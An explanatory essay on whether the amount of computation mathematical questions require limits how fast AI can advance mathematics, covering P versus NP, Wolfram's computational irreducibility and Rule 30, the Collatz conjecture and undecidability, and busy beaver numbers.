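# Limits that search and computation set on how fast AI can advance mathematics

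## What it means for a mathematical question to cost computation

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how many steps and how much memory it takes to answer questions of a given kind. It bears on a common forecast that mathematics is the science a fast-improving artificial intelligence (AI) could speed up most. The reasoning is that mathematics is pure thought and needs no telescopes or drug trials, so a faster thinker should produce it faster, with no obvious ceiling. The opposing claim is that some mathematical truths require a fixed amount of computation however intelligent the reasoner, so past some point better thinking stops helping.

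In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the research organisation Forethought expects physical experiments to slow science once AI makes thinking plentiful. But it argues that a century's worth of development could still happen in a decade, even with no progress in medicine and high-energy particle physics, if there were enough progress in mathematics, computer science and other fields that rely little on experiment. The online essay *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* says it is plausible that for several years around 2030 AI will be vastly superhuman at mathematics but still worse than people at most white-collar jobs.

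DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, explains why mathematics might be the first field affected. The problem, the candidate answers and the decisive check all fit inside a computer, so the result of one attempt feeds straight into the next. His example is the degree–diameter problem, which asks for the largest network in which no point has more than a set number of links and no two points lie more than a set number of links apart. A public table tracks the records for 126 versions of the problem. Between January and 7 October 2026, its maintainers logged 192 new records across 80 of those versions. The log is incomplete for earlier years, and it doesn't establish that AI caused the burst. DeBardeleben also notes that these systems still use finite computation, which is the basis for the opposing claim.

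Alan Cobham argued in 1965 that the difficulty of computing something is intrinsic to it, just as uncomputability is, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity*. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* argues that the amount of computation an answer requires matters to philosophy as well as engineering, even when we know that a computer could eventually reach the answer.

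### Steps, and how fast they multiply

An algorithm is a list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgment. Its running time is the number of basic steps it takes. Euclid's algorithm determines whether two numbers share a divisor larger than 1. It divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is 0. Starting from 48 and 35, the remainders are 13, 9, 4, 1 and 0, and the 1 just before the 0 means that the two numbers share no such divisor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, the number of divisions is at most five times the base-10 logarithm of the larger number, so two 400-digit numbers require at most 2,000 divisions.

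The simplest form of trial division finds a number's divisors by trying every smaller number in turn, so a 400-digit number can take something like 10^400 attempts. The amount of computation is judged relative to the length of the input, and a number is exponentially larger than the count of digits needed to write it. Sixty binary digits are enough to write a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds.

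If n is the length of the input, an algorithm runs in polynomial time when its step count stays below a constant multiple of some fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^3. It runs in exponential time when the count grows like 2^n, or another fixed number above 1 raised to the power n. Doubling n multiplies n^2 by four but squares 2^n. Theorists usually quote the worst case, which is the step count for the input of each length that takes the most steps. Trial division, for example, finds a divisor of an even number on the first attempt but has to try every candidate divisor when the number is prime.

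By convention, an algorithm counts as feasible if it runs in polynomial time, but this rule of thumb has known exceptions. Stephen Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, points out that no computer could ever run a program of n^100 steps, even on an input of length n = 10. An algorithm that takes 2^(0.000001n) steps is exponential but quick on any input of ordinary size.

### Checking an answer and finding one

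Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, use Sudoku to explain the best-known open question in computer science, the P versus NP problem. A Sudoku solution can take an hour to find but only seconds to check. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Everything in P is also in NP, because an algorithm that solves a problem in polynomial time can confirm a "yes" without a certificate. The open question is whether the two classes are the same.

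The standard member of NP is SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can come out true. In the special case 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses with at most three variables each, and every clause must hold. Cook gives this one, with a bar for "or" and a minus sign for "not":

(P | Q | R) and (−P | Q | −R) and (P | −Q | S) and (−P | −R | −S)

Setting P and Q to true and R and S to false satisfies all four clauses. This assignment is the certificate, and anyone can check it in a few seconds. Exhaustive search, which checks every candidate without using the problem's structure, would try up to 16 assignments here, nine of which work. With n variables, there are 2^n possible assignments.

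SAT matters beyond logic because it is NP-complete, so every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Cook proved this in 1971 by showing how to turn the procedure that checks a problem's certificates into a formula that describes the procedure's run, with the unknown certificate as variables. The formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when a valid certificate exists. A fast algorithm for SAT, or for any other NP-complete problem, would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

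Finding a clique in a network is one problem that seems to require a great deal of computation. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post of 3 December 2026 on the research blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of a boss at Meta who wants 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a significantly faster way than trying all the groups of 300, and there are more than 10^263 such groups among a thousand people. The post still lists P versus NP as open, though most computer scientists expect the two classes to differ.

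### A century of exhaustive search

Suppose a machine checks 10^18 candidates a second, a generous rate, since one check takes many elementary steps. A century has about 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, so the machine could check about 3.2 × 10^27 candidates in that time. That is enough to try every setting of 91 yes-or-no variables, but not 92. A machine a million times faster could try every setting of 111 variables in the same time.

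| Yes-or-no variables | Candidates | At 10^18 checks a second | At 10^24 checks a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1 second | 1 microsecond |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 14 days | 1 second |
| 91 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 78 years | 41 minutes |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40,000 years | 15 days |
| 111 | 2.6 × 10^33 | 82 million years | 82 years |
| 120 | 1.3 × 10^36 | 42 billion years | 42,000 years |

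If solving a problem with n variables takes 2^n steps, a machine a million times faster can handle about twenty more variables in the same time, because each extra variable doubles the work and a million is about twenty doublings. If the number of steps grew as n^2 instead, the faster machine could handle inputs a thousand times as long.

A better method helps more than the faster machine does. John D. Cook's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026) describes an algorithm that Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985. The number of steps it takes on 3-SAT grows like 1.618^n, multiplied by a factor that depends on the length of the formula. Ignoring that factor, the slower machine could handle about 131 variables in a century, 40 more than with exhaustive search. A method that gets the answer in substantially fewer steps than exhaustive search is called a shortcut. The 1985 algorithm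 is a shortcut, although its running time is still exponential.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematicians mostly want proofs, and it is possible to search for those too. A formal system has axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) use Peano arithmetic as their example in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*. It builds the whole numbers from 0 and a successor symbol S, so S0 is 1 and SS0 is 2. Two of its axioms, x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y), define addition. The second axiom turns S0 + S0 into S(S0 + 0), and the first turns that into SS0, which proves that 1 + 1 = 2.

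A computer can check such a derivation mechanically, step by step, using a fixed set of rules called a proof system. Recent AI mathematics most often uses Lean, a programming language and proof checker with a large library of finished proofs called Mathlib. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public attempt on P versus NP by a fleet of AI agents, in which no claim counts until Lean accepts it. After about twenty hours, the project's site showed 457 checked lemmas (intermediate results) and five refuted claims, but P versus NP remained open.

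Finding the derivation takes the most computation. Barkeshli and colleagues use a deliberately silly rule to illustrate how fast the number of statements can grow. The rule joins every pair of k statements with "and", then repeats this on the results. After j rounds there are roughly k^(2^j) statements. Ten true statements become about 10^32 in five rounds, and although the new ones are also true, they aren't worth reading.

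Formal proofs also connect mathematics to P versus NP. Because a computer can check a formal proof in polynomial time, the question "does this statement have a proof of at most so many lines?" has the form of an NP problem, with the proof as the certificate. Cook concludes that a practical algorithm for an NP-complete problem would let a computer find a formal proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length. A proof that P = NP might help much less because, as Basu and Sabin note, it need not provide a method fast enough to use.

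AI systems add a second kind of computation, called inference compute, which a trained model uses while it works on a problem. It does not include the computation used to train the model. A common unit is the output token, a word or piece of a word that the model writes. Doubling inference compute makes it possible to run twice as many copies of a model or, as Forethought points out, to give each copy twice as long to reason. Tokens and search steps need to be counted separately, because a model could write a program for the 91-variable search in a few hundred tokens, and the program would then run for most of a century.

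### Four different limits

"Too hard for any computer" can mean at least four things, and writers often run them together.

Some families of questions are undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm, however slow, correctly answers every question in the family. Alan Turing proved this for the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. Particular cases can still be easy. For example, a program that only prints one word obviously stops.

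For other families of questions, a method exists but every method is slow. Presburger arithmetic consists of the statements about whole numbers that use addition but no multiplication. An algorithm can tell the true ones from the false ones, but Fischer and Rabin proved that any such algorithm needs at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps on its worst inputs of length n, for some fixed c above zero. This kind of theorem, called a lower bound, covers even algorithms that nobody has thought of yet, but it concerns only the worst case, so some questions in the family may still be quick to answer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, Dean and Naibo (2024) argue that finding proofs is hard for any computational system. They also take seriously the possibility that the questions mathematicians choose to study are easier, or harder, than is typical.

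A single yes-or-no question can't be undecidable or slow in this sense, because one of two trivial programs, one that prints "yes" and one that prints "no", answers it correctly. The difficulty is knowing which program is correct. But a single statement may be provable from given axioms in a given proof system and still have no proof short enough for anyone to write down. Dean and Naibo mention statements for which the axioms give a short proof that a proof exists, while every proof of the statement itself is astronomically long. They add that the known examples are contrived.

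Finally, a question may take a lot of computation because nobody knows a fast method. This was long true of testing whether a number is prime, until Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena published a polynomial-time test in 2004. It is still true of SAT. Whether a problem is undecidable, whether every method for it is slow and whether every proof is long don't depend on what anyone has discovered, but a new algorithm can end the lack of a known fast method. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely used assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time, though whether 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm is still unknown.

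## Computational irreducibility

The best-known argument that some answers require a fixed amount of computation comes from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. Much of physics consists of finding formulas that skip steps, so that an astronomer can work out where a planet will be in a century without calculating every position along the way. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), Wolfram argued that such shortcuts work only when the method of prediction is computationally more sophisticated than the system it predicts. No method is more sophisticated than a universal computer, which can run any program, so in general the only way to learn what a universal computer will do is to run it. Wolfram called this property computational irreducibility and suspected that most physical systems have it.

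In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram based computational irreducibility on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple can do computations as sophisticated as any other system's. He concluded that predicting an irreducible system takes "almost as many steps of computation" as the system itself takes. The principle is a conjecture, which he supports with many computer experiments.

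Wolfram's essay *Can AI Solve Science?* argues that an AI can't shortcut an irreducible process any more than a person can, because it also has to compute its predictions. He also trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of one such process. It predicted the simple regions well and the complicated ones only roughly. This is weak evidence about mathematics, since the network was small and continuing patterns is very different from looking for a theorem.

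### Rule 90 and Rule 30

Most of Wolfram's examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and a fixed rule computes the next row from each cell and its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 256 rules.

Under Rule 90, a new cell is 1 when the old left and right neighbours differ. Under Rule 30, the new cell is 1 when exactly one of two things is true: the left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is 1. Starting from a single 1, the first rows look like this:

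| Step | Pascal's triangle | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 3, 1 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 reproduces Pascal's triangle, in which each number is the sum of the two above it, with 1 for each odd number, 0 for each even number, and extra zeros for spacing. That gives a shortcut, because there is a quick test for whether an entry is odd. Entry j of row t, counting both from 0, is odd exactly when the binary form of t has a 1 everywhere that the binary form of j has a 1. For example, 1,000,000 is 11110100001001000000 in binary, so in that row entry 64 (1000000) is odd and entry 65 (1000001) is even.

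Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) point out in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* that reaching row n by simulation takes about n^2 cell updates. For the millionth row, that is about 10^12 updates, which the shortcut replaces with a comparison of 20 binary digits.

Nobody has found anything similar for the centre column of Rule 30, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $10,000 for a proof answering each of three questions, which ask whether the column ever starts repeating, whether 0 and 1 occur equally often in the long run, and whether computing the nth cell takes at least about n steps. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a project page about the first question, still listed all three as open in October 2026. Wolfram's team has computed a billion cells, which look random, but no finite number of cells can settle the first two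 questions.

The third question is closest to irreducibility, but it sets a weaker requirement than the word suggests. Simulation takes about n^2 updates, so even if computing the nth cell must take at least n steps, a method could still get the millionth cell in a million steps instead of a trillion.

*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) gives a partial result about machines that have a fixed number of internal states, read the binary digits of n from the last digit, and output the nth cell. Any such machine that computes the centre column needs at least 8,191 states. This excludes a very simple shortcut of the kind that works for Rule 90, but it doesn't exclude a machine with 10,000 states, which would still be a tiny program.

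The second question is easier when the starting row is random. If a fair coin toss sets each cell of that row, each later cell is also 1 with probability one half, because the left neighbour is equally likely to flip the result or leave it unchanged. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) gives this result and adds that it implies nothing about the column grown from a single 1.

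### Which shortcuts count

A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome in substantially fewer steps than running it takes. A precise definition must specify what a step is and how many fewer steps count as substantial.

One way to speed up an elementary cellular automaton is to compute several steps at once. A cell's value after ten steps depends on 21 neighbouring cells in the starting row, so a table of 2^21 entries, about two million, can replace the ten steps with one lookup. Wolfram argues that this may save no real effort, because the new rule is more complicated than the old one.

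A general version of the trick works for Turing machines, which are idealised computers with a finite program that read and write symbols on endless tapes. Given any such machine, another can do the same job in a tenth of the time, or a millionth, plus the time it takes to read the input, by packing many symbols into one. For this reason theorists ignore constant factors, although a factor of a million matters a great deal in practice.

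The number of steps a computation takes also depends on the type of machine. Zwirn and Delahaye give the example of checking whether a word of length n reads the same backwards, which takes about n^2 steps on a machine with one tape and about n on a machine with two. However many tapes are added, the number of steps can't fall below roughly the square root of the number needed with one tape.

They then consider several plausible definitions of irreducibility that fail. Under one, a process is irreducible if its states take longer and longer programs to describe, but this would include an automaton that just adds a black cell at each end of a black bar, which is trivial behaviour. Under another, a process is irreducible if the shortest program for each state has to run for a long time. This would exclude every process that outputs a single "yes" or "no" at each step, because a one-line program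 can print either word. The difficulty has to lie in finding one program that works for every step n.

Under Zwirn and Delahaye's final definition, a process is irreducible if every program that can compute its nth state for all n has to pass through something close to all the earlier states on the way. "Close" means that a second, fixed program can recover each earlier state from the data on the tape, in a time that becomes negligible next to the average time per step of the best simulation. They prove that no program can beat the best simulation of such a process by more than a constant factor.

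They leave open whether any explicit process meets the definition, but suggest candidates including the powers of 2 written in base 10, the factorials, the prime numbers, Rule 30 and Rule 110. The powers of 2 don't qualify. Listing them up to 2^n takes about n^2 steps, because the numbers get longer, while computing 2^n by repeated squaring with fast multiplication takes only about n log n. For example, repeated squaring reaches 2^1024 in ten multiplications instead of 1,024 doublings. The factorials fail for a similar reason, and number theorists can find the nth prime without listing the earlier ones. Three of these candidates therefore have shortcuts, which is a reason for caution about the rest.

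A follow-up, *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), cites work by Reisinger and colleagues in which irreducibility seems to depend on how one represents the problem. According to *Explaining Emergence* (2023), no one had yet proved that Rule 110 is irreducible in the formal sense. Wolfram has had more success by comparing only small Turing machines. In *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation*, he enumerates these machines and finds computations that none of them can do faster, though a larger machine might.

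### What complexity theory can prove

The time hierarchy theorem is the firmest result in this area. It shows that slightly more time lets computers solve problems they could not solve before. For example, some problems can be solved in about n^2 (log n)^2 steps but not in n^2 steps.

The proof constructs such a problem using a program D, whose input is the text of another program. D runs that program on the program's own text for about n^2 steps and then gives the opposite answer. A program that solved D's problem within n^2 steps would have to agree with D on every input, but D would give the opposite answer when the input was that program's text, so no such program exists. D takes a bit longer than n^2 steps because simulating another program adds overhead. The argument doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, but the problem it constructs is artificial.

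Zwirn and Delahaye use this theorem to make Wolfram's original argument precise. A universal machine can imitate any other machine with very little slowdown. A method that greatly sped up the universal machine on all inputs would therefore also speed up every program it can run, including those that must be slow by the hierarchy theorem. So no such method can gain more than a factor of about (log n)^2. This limit applies to any reasoner, human or AI, but it is a limit on methods that work for all programs and inputs, while Wolfram's prize questions are about a single starting row.

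Rule 110 is the simplest cellular automaton known to be universal. Matthew Cook proved it universal in a 2004 paper, but his construction ran exponentially slower than the computer it simulated. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods removed the exponential slowdown in 2006, and so proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. The prediction problem is to find the value of a cell after t steps from a given starting row. P-complete means that this problem is in P and every other problem in P translates into it easily.

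If a huge number of processors working in parallel could predict Rule 110 in time that grew only as a power of log t, they could solve every problem in P that quickly, relative to the size of its input. Most theorists doubt this is possible, though nobody has proved it impossible. A smaller saving, such as from t^2 steps to t^1.5, would be consistent with the theorem.

Manuel Blum's 1967 speed-up theorem shows that some problems have no fastest program. For any rate of improvement, such as going from T steps to log T steps, there is a yes-or-no problem for which any program can be improved at that rate on all but finitely many inputs. The improved program can then be improved in the same way, and so on forever. A note in *A New Kind of Science* mentions 1960s work on such endlessly reducible computations.

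A problem like this has no fastest simulation, so Zwirn and Delahaye's definition has nothing to compare other programs with. Blum's theorem doesn't make hard problems easy, because if every program can be improved from T steps to log T, and the result can be improved again endlessly, even the improved programs must be extraordinarily slow. The problems are also artificial, like those in the hierarchy theorem.

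### Easy questions about irreducible processes

The main objection to drawing large conclusions from computational irreducibility is that people may not need to know the exact state of an irreducible process. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested this in 2004 by coarse-graining cellular automata. They grouped neighbouring cells in a row into blocks, reduced each block to a single symbol, which lost some information, and looked for a rule that predicted how the shorter row would change.

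In Rule 90, for example, a cell's value after two steps depends only on the starting values of the cells two places to its left and right. If we group the cells in pairs and keep only the left cell of each pair, the shorter row also follows Rule 90, and each of its steps corresponds to two steps of the original row.

With blocks of up to four cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. These included Rule 110, so a process can be universal and still be predictable at a coarser level. They found none for the other 16, including Rule 30. A coarse-graining can also discard the information someone wants, so having one doesn't necessarily make a rule easy to predict in any useful way.

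Even Rule 30 has some order. The Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler page describes a proved pattern along the automaton's right edge, where a triangle of zeros touches the edge at every second row. The triangle's width depends only on how many times 2 divides the row number. Diagonals parallel to that edge also repeat, but their periods grow quickly, and the 54th repeats only after 4,194,304 rows. The centre column crosses deeper and deeper diagonals, so these patterns haven't helped with the prize questions.

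Wolfram accepts the objection up to a point. He ends his 1985 paper by granting that simpler computations may answer some questions about irreducible systems. In *Can AI Solve Science?* he adds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", which AI may help to find. But he doesn't think the pockets cover everything, and scientists can't always limit themselves to questions inside the pockets, because some of their questions come from the natural world.

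Mathematicians have more choice over what they study. In *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?* (2026), Wolfram says that great mathematics is defined above all by its questions. Perhaps, then, the mathematics that people care about lies entirely inside the pockets of computational reducibility, where shortcuts exist. Wolfram thinks it doesn't, because mathematics is hard and we keep having to compute things. That evidence seems too weak, since mathematics would also feel hard if the shortcuts existed and nobody had found them yet, as happened with 3-SAT until 2026.

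### What this means for a named problem

If somebody proved that the centre column of Rule 30 was irreducible, no AI could have a fast method for computing its nth cell for every n. The proof wouldn't show that any particular cell was hard to compute, because a program could store the answer. It would also apply only to Rule 30, so extending it to a famous conjecture would require showing that any proof of the conjecture must contain the same computation.

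Usually nobody has proved that a given computation has no shortcut. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the limits of superintelligence, argues that the theorems in this area concern the worst case, and that the lack of a known shortcut usually doesn't establish that none exists. It can be hard either to find a shortcut or to prove that there isn't one. No algorithm can decide for every program whether a faster one exists, and Gregory Chaitin proved that a related property, having no description much shorter than the object itself, can be proved in only finitely many cases.

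Irreducibility also limits the computation of a process's values, which is different from proving theorems about it. A recent result on the first prize question illustrates the difference. Erica Jen had already proved that at most one column of a Rule 30 pattern grown from finitely many 1s can end up repeating. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proved that no column can settle on a single value forever, though one might still repeat with a longer period.

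The argument works from right to left. Under Rule 30, a cell, its right neighbour and the cell's next value together determine its left neighbour. Suppose the centre column is 0 at every step. Then that column and the right half of the starting row determine the whole left half. Unless the row is all zeros, the left half has a 1 at every odd distance beyond some point, and so contains infinitely many 1s. A nonzero starting row with only finitely many 1s therefore cannot produce a centre column of zeros. A similar argument rules out a column of 1s. The proof takes a few pages and covers infinitely many rows without computing the value of any distant cell.

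## Undecidable problems and Collatz-type iterations

Condrey's theorem about Rule 30 settles a question about an endless process in a few pages, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can determine for every program whether it ever stops. His proof uses the same trick as the time hierarchy theorem. Suppose a program H could always determine this correctly. A programmer could then write a program X that reads the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, X would stop exactly if H predicts that it won't, so no such H exists.

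Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is about proofs, but Turing's result gives a quick way to see why it holds. Suppose a computer can list a set of axioms, and the axioms prove only true statements. The computer could then test whether a program stops by running it and, between steps, checking all possible proofs in order for one that shows it never stops. If the axioms proved every true statement of the form "this program never stops", this test would always end, and that would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So at least one program runs forever although the axioms can't prove it. Gödel's own argument builds a sentence about whole numbers that amounts to "these axioms do not prove this sentence". If the axioms proved it, they would prove something false, so they don't prove it, and the sentence is true.

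Undecidability is a property of a whole family of questions, such as the halting problem, and is easily confused with independence. A single statement is independent of a list of axioms if it can be neither proved nor refuted from them, though stronger axioms may settle it.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first failure. If the conjecture were false, the program would eventually stop, and its finite run would be a disproof. So if the standard axioms can't settle the conjecture, it must be true.

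### The Collatz conjecture

Take a positive whole number. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1. Then repeat. Starting from 7, this gives

7, 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

That orbit takes 16 steps. The orbit of 27 takes 111 and climbs as high as 9,232. The Collatz conjecture, now almost a century old, is that every starting number reaches 1. It would be false if some orbit entered another cycle, which anyone could check, or grew forever, which running the iteration could never confirm. Nobody has found a program that would stop if and only if the conjecture were false, so the argument about Goldbach's conjecture doesn't apply here.

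The odd step always produces an even number, so mathematicians often combine it with the halving that follows, turning N into (3N + 1)/2. In the 1970s Riho Terras showed that the pattern of odd and even numbers over the first k combined steps depends only on the starting number's remainder on division by 2^k, and that each of the 2^k possible patterns corresponds to exactly one remainder. For a large starting number chosen at random, the sequence of odd and even numbers therefore behaves at first like a series of coin tosses. Each odd number is multiplied by about 3/2 and each even number by 1/2, so two steps typically shrink the number to about 3/4 of its size.

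The same structure speeds up computer checks. By 2025 David Barina's computing project had checked every starting number up to 2^71, or about 2.4 × 10^21. A program can stop following an orbit once it falls below its starting number, because the program has already checked the smaller numbers. Any number 4m + 1 above 1 falls to 3m + 1 in two combined steps, so it needs no check. Similar algebra leaves only three of every sixteen starting numbers to test, and longer tables of remainders leave fewer.

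Barina's program also does several odd steps at once. For example, 7 + 1 is 2^3, so the next three combined steps from 7 are all odd. The program can do them together by multiplying 8 by (3/2)^3 to get 27, then subtracting 1 to get 26. These savings are large, but doubling the range still roughly doubles the computation. A long run of successes also doesn't guarantee that a conjecture is true, since George Pólya's conjecture about prime factors first fails at 906,150,257.

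### Almost every orbit

The coin-toss argument covers only about as many steps as the starting number has binary digits. Ivan Korec used such arguments to show that almost every orbit starting at N falls below N^θ, for any θ above about 0.7924. In *Almost all orbits of the Collatz map attain almost bounded values*, Tao (2019) proved that, for any function f that tends to infinity, however slowly, almost every orbit falls below f(N). He found a way to choose N at random so that, once the orbit has fallen some distance, the number it has reached still looks like a random choice of the same kind, which let him apply the argument again.

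"Almost every" here means that the numbers whose orbits fall that low have logarithmic density 1. If each number N has weight 1/N, the logarithmic density of a set is the limit, as x grows, of its share of the total weight up to x. Natural density, which Korec used, counts every number equally and is more demanding. Numbers that begin with the digit 1 have a logarithmic density of about 0.30 but no natural density, because their share of the numbers up to x keeps swinging between one ninth and five ninths. Under either definition, a set of density 1 can leave out infinitely many numbers. Since f has to grow, Tao's theorem also doesn't show that almost every orbit reaches 1.

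AI systems extended these results in 2026. Lech Mazur published several Lean-checked theorems on ProofAtlas, a site where AI agents pursue different proof routes in parallel and challenge one another's attempts. One theorem replaces Tao's logarithmic density with natural density and adds that the descent takes at most 436 log N steps. Another shows that a fixed positive fraction of starting numbers reach 1 within 10.46 ln N steps. A 2003 result guaranteed only that about x^0.84 of the numbers up to x reach 1, a vanishing share. The new time bound is close to the coin-toss model's average of (3/ln(4/3)) ln N, or about 10.43 ln N, steps.

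A third theorem shows that for any target not divisible by 3, at least x^0.90 numbers up to x eventually reach that target, once x is large enough. A single counterexample to the Collatz conjecture would therefore imply many others, because its orbit contains numbers not divisible by 3, and every number that reaches one of those is also a counterexample.

In *Coalescence of orbits, natural density of invariant sets and primes*, Petojević and Tamura (2026) study how two orbits that start a fixed distance apart merge. They prove that, for a broad class of Collatz-type maps, the chance that the orbits haven't merged in a certain strict sense after n steps shrinks like 1/√n. Leen had already proved this for the Collatz map itself. Petojević and Tamura then use merging to show that the orbits of almost all prime starting numbers also fall below any growing bound.

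None of these theorems rules out a single orbit that never reaches 1. *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) gives a proof that every orbit reaches 1, but the proof depends on an extra hypothesis. According to the paper, the remaining difficulty is getting from almost every orbit to every orbit.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance and Lean had accepted. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks every proof. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report. An older version of an independent checker also accepted the proof, because of a separate bug. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Paulson writes that he knows of no case where an independent checker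 caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura, who created Lean, still thinks a second checker is worthwhile, because this proof needed a different bug to pass each checker. The conjecture remains open.

### Iterations that run programs

The best-known reason to think the Collatz conjecture might be out of reach is John Conway's discovery that similar iterations can run arbitrary programs. His 1987 programming language, FRACTRAN, is a simple example. A FRACTRAN program is a list of fractions, and its whole memory is one number N. At each step, the program multiplies N by the first fraction on the list that gives a whole number, and it stops if none does.

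The FRACTRAN program consisting of the single fraction 3/2 does addition. Starting from 2^2 × 3^1 = 12, it produces 18 and then 27 = 3^3, where it stops because 27 is odd. It has added the exponent of 2 to the exponent of 3, computing 2 + 1 = 3. The exponent of each prime serves as a counter. A fraction adds to some counters and subtracts from others, and it applies only if no counter would fall below zero. Marvin Minsky had shown that a machine with a few counters can carry out any computation, so FRACTRAN can too.

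The remainder when N is divided by a fixed number determines which fraction applies. The Collatz rule also depends only on a remainder, because it uses whether N is odd or even. Conway had already proved in 1972 that no algorithm can decide, for every such rule and every starting number, whether the orbit reaches 1.

In 2007, Stuart Kurtz and Janos Simon proved that the full generalized Collatz problem is Π⁰₂-complete. The problem is to decide, for a given rule, whether applying it repeatedly takes every positive whole number to 1. Each rule fixes a modulus m and replaces x by a_i x + b_i when x leaves remainder i on division by m, where the a_i and b_i are fractions chosen so that the result is always whole. Π⁰₂ is the class of questions of the form "for every x, is there a y that passes this mechanical check?", and completeness means that an algorithm can translate every question in the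 class into this problem. For example, there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2 if, for every x, there is such a pair above x. This has the required form, so an algorithm can construct a Collatz-type rule that sends every positive whole number to 1 exactly if there are infinitely many such pairs. The generalized problem is harder than the halting problem, since even a device that answered every halting question correctly couldn't solve it.

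Kurtz and Simon's theorem that the generalized problem is undecidable doesn't show that the original 3N + 1 problem is hard, because the generalized family includes easy rules as well as hard ones. If we replace 3N + 1 by N + 1, every odd number above 1 becomes smaller after the next halving, so every orbit reaches 1. Under 5N + 1, some orbits never reach 1, because 13 leads back to 13 after ten steps. To show that the original rule inherits the family's difficulty, somebody would have to encode computations in the 3N + 1 rule itself, and nobody has. Even that would only show that a family of questions about different starting numbers is undecidable. The conjecture is a single statement, so it can't be undecidable in this sense. It could be independent of some axioms, but the theorem doesn't imply that either.

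### Busy beavers

Conway's constructions leave open how complicated a program has to be before its behaviour becomes hard to predict. Busy beavers provide a way to measure this. For each n, there are finitely many Turing machines with n states that read and write 0s and 1s. When started on a tape of 0s, some run forever and the rest eventually stop. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any machine that stops. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

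Anyone who knew BB(n) could run an n-state machine for BB(n) steps to tell whether it ever stops, because a machine still running after that would never stop. As Scott Aaronson explains in *BusyBeaver(5) is now known to be 47,176,870*, it follows that no algorithm can compute BB(n) for every n, and that BB(n) grows faster than any computable function.

In September 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state Turing machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, which a laptop can simulate in about a second. Proving that no five-state machine runs longer before stopping took until 2024, because it required showing that every five-state machine still running after that many steps never stops. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (The bbchallenge Collaboration, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) presents the proof, which was produced by an online group, many of them amateurs.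 After removing machines equivalent to others, the group had about 181 million to examine, of which about a quarter stop.

For nearly all the rest, they used deciders, programs that each look for one kind of reason why a machine can't stop. One, Loops, finds machines that repeat the same moves, perhaps further along the tape each time. Another, NGramCPS, collects every short string of symbols that could surround the machine's position on the tape. If none leads to a halt, the machine runs forever.

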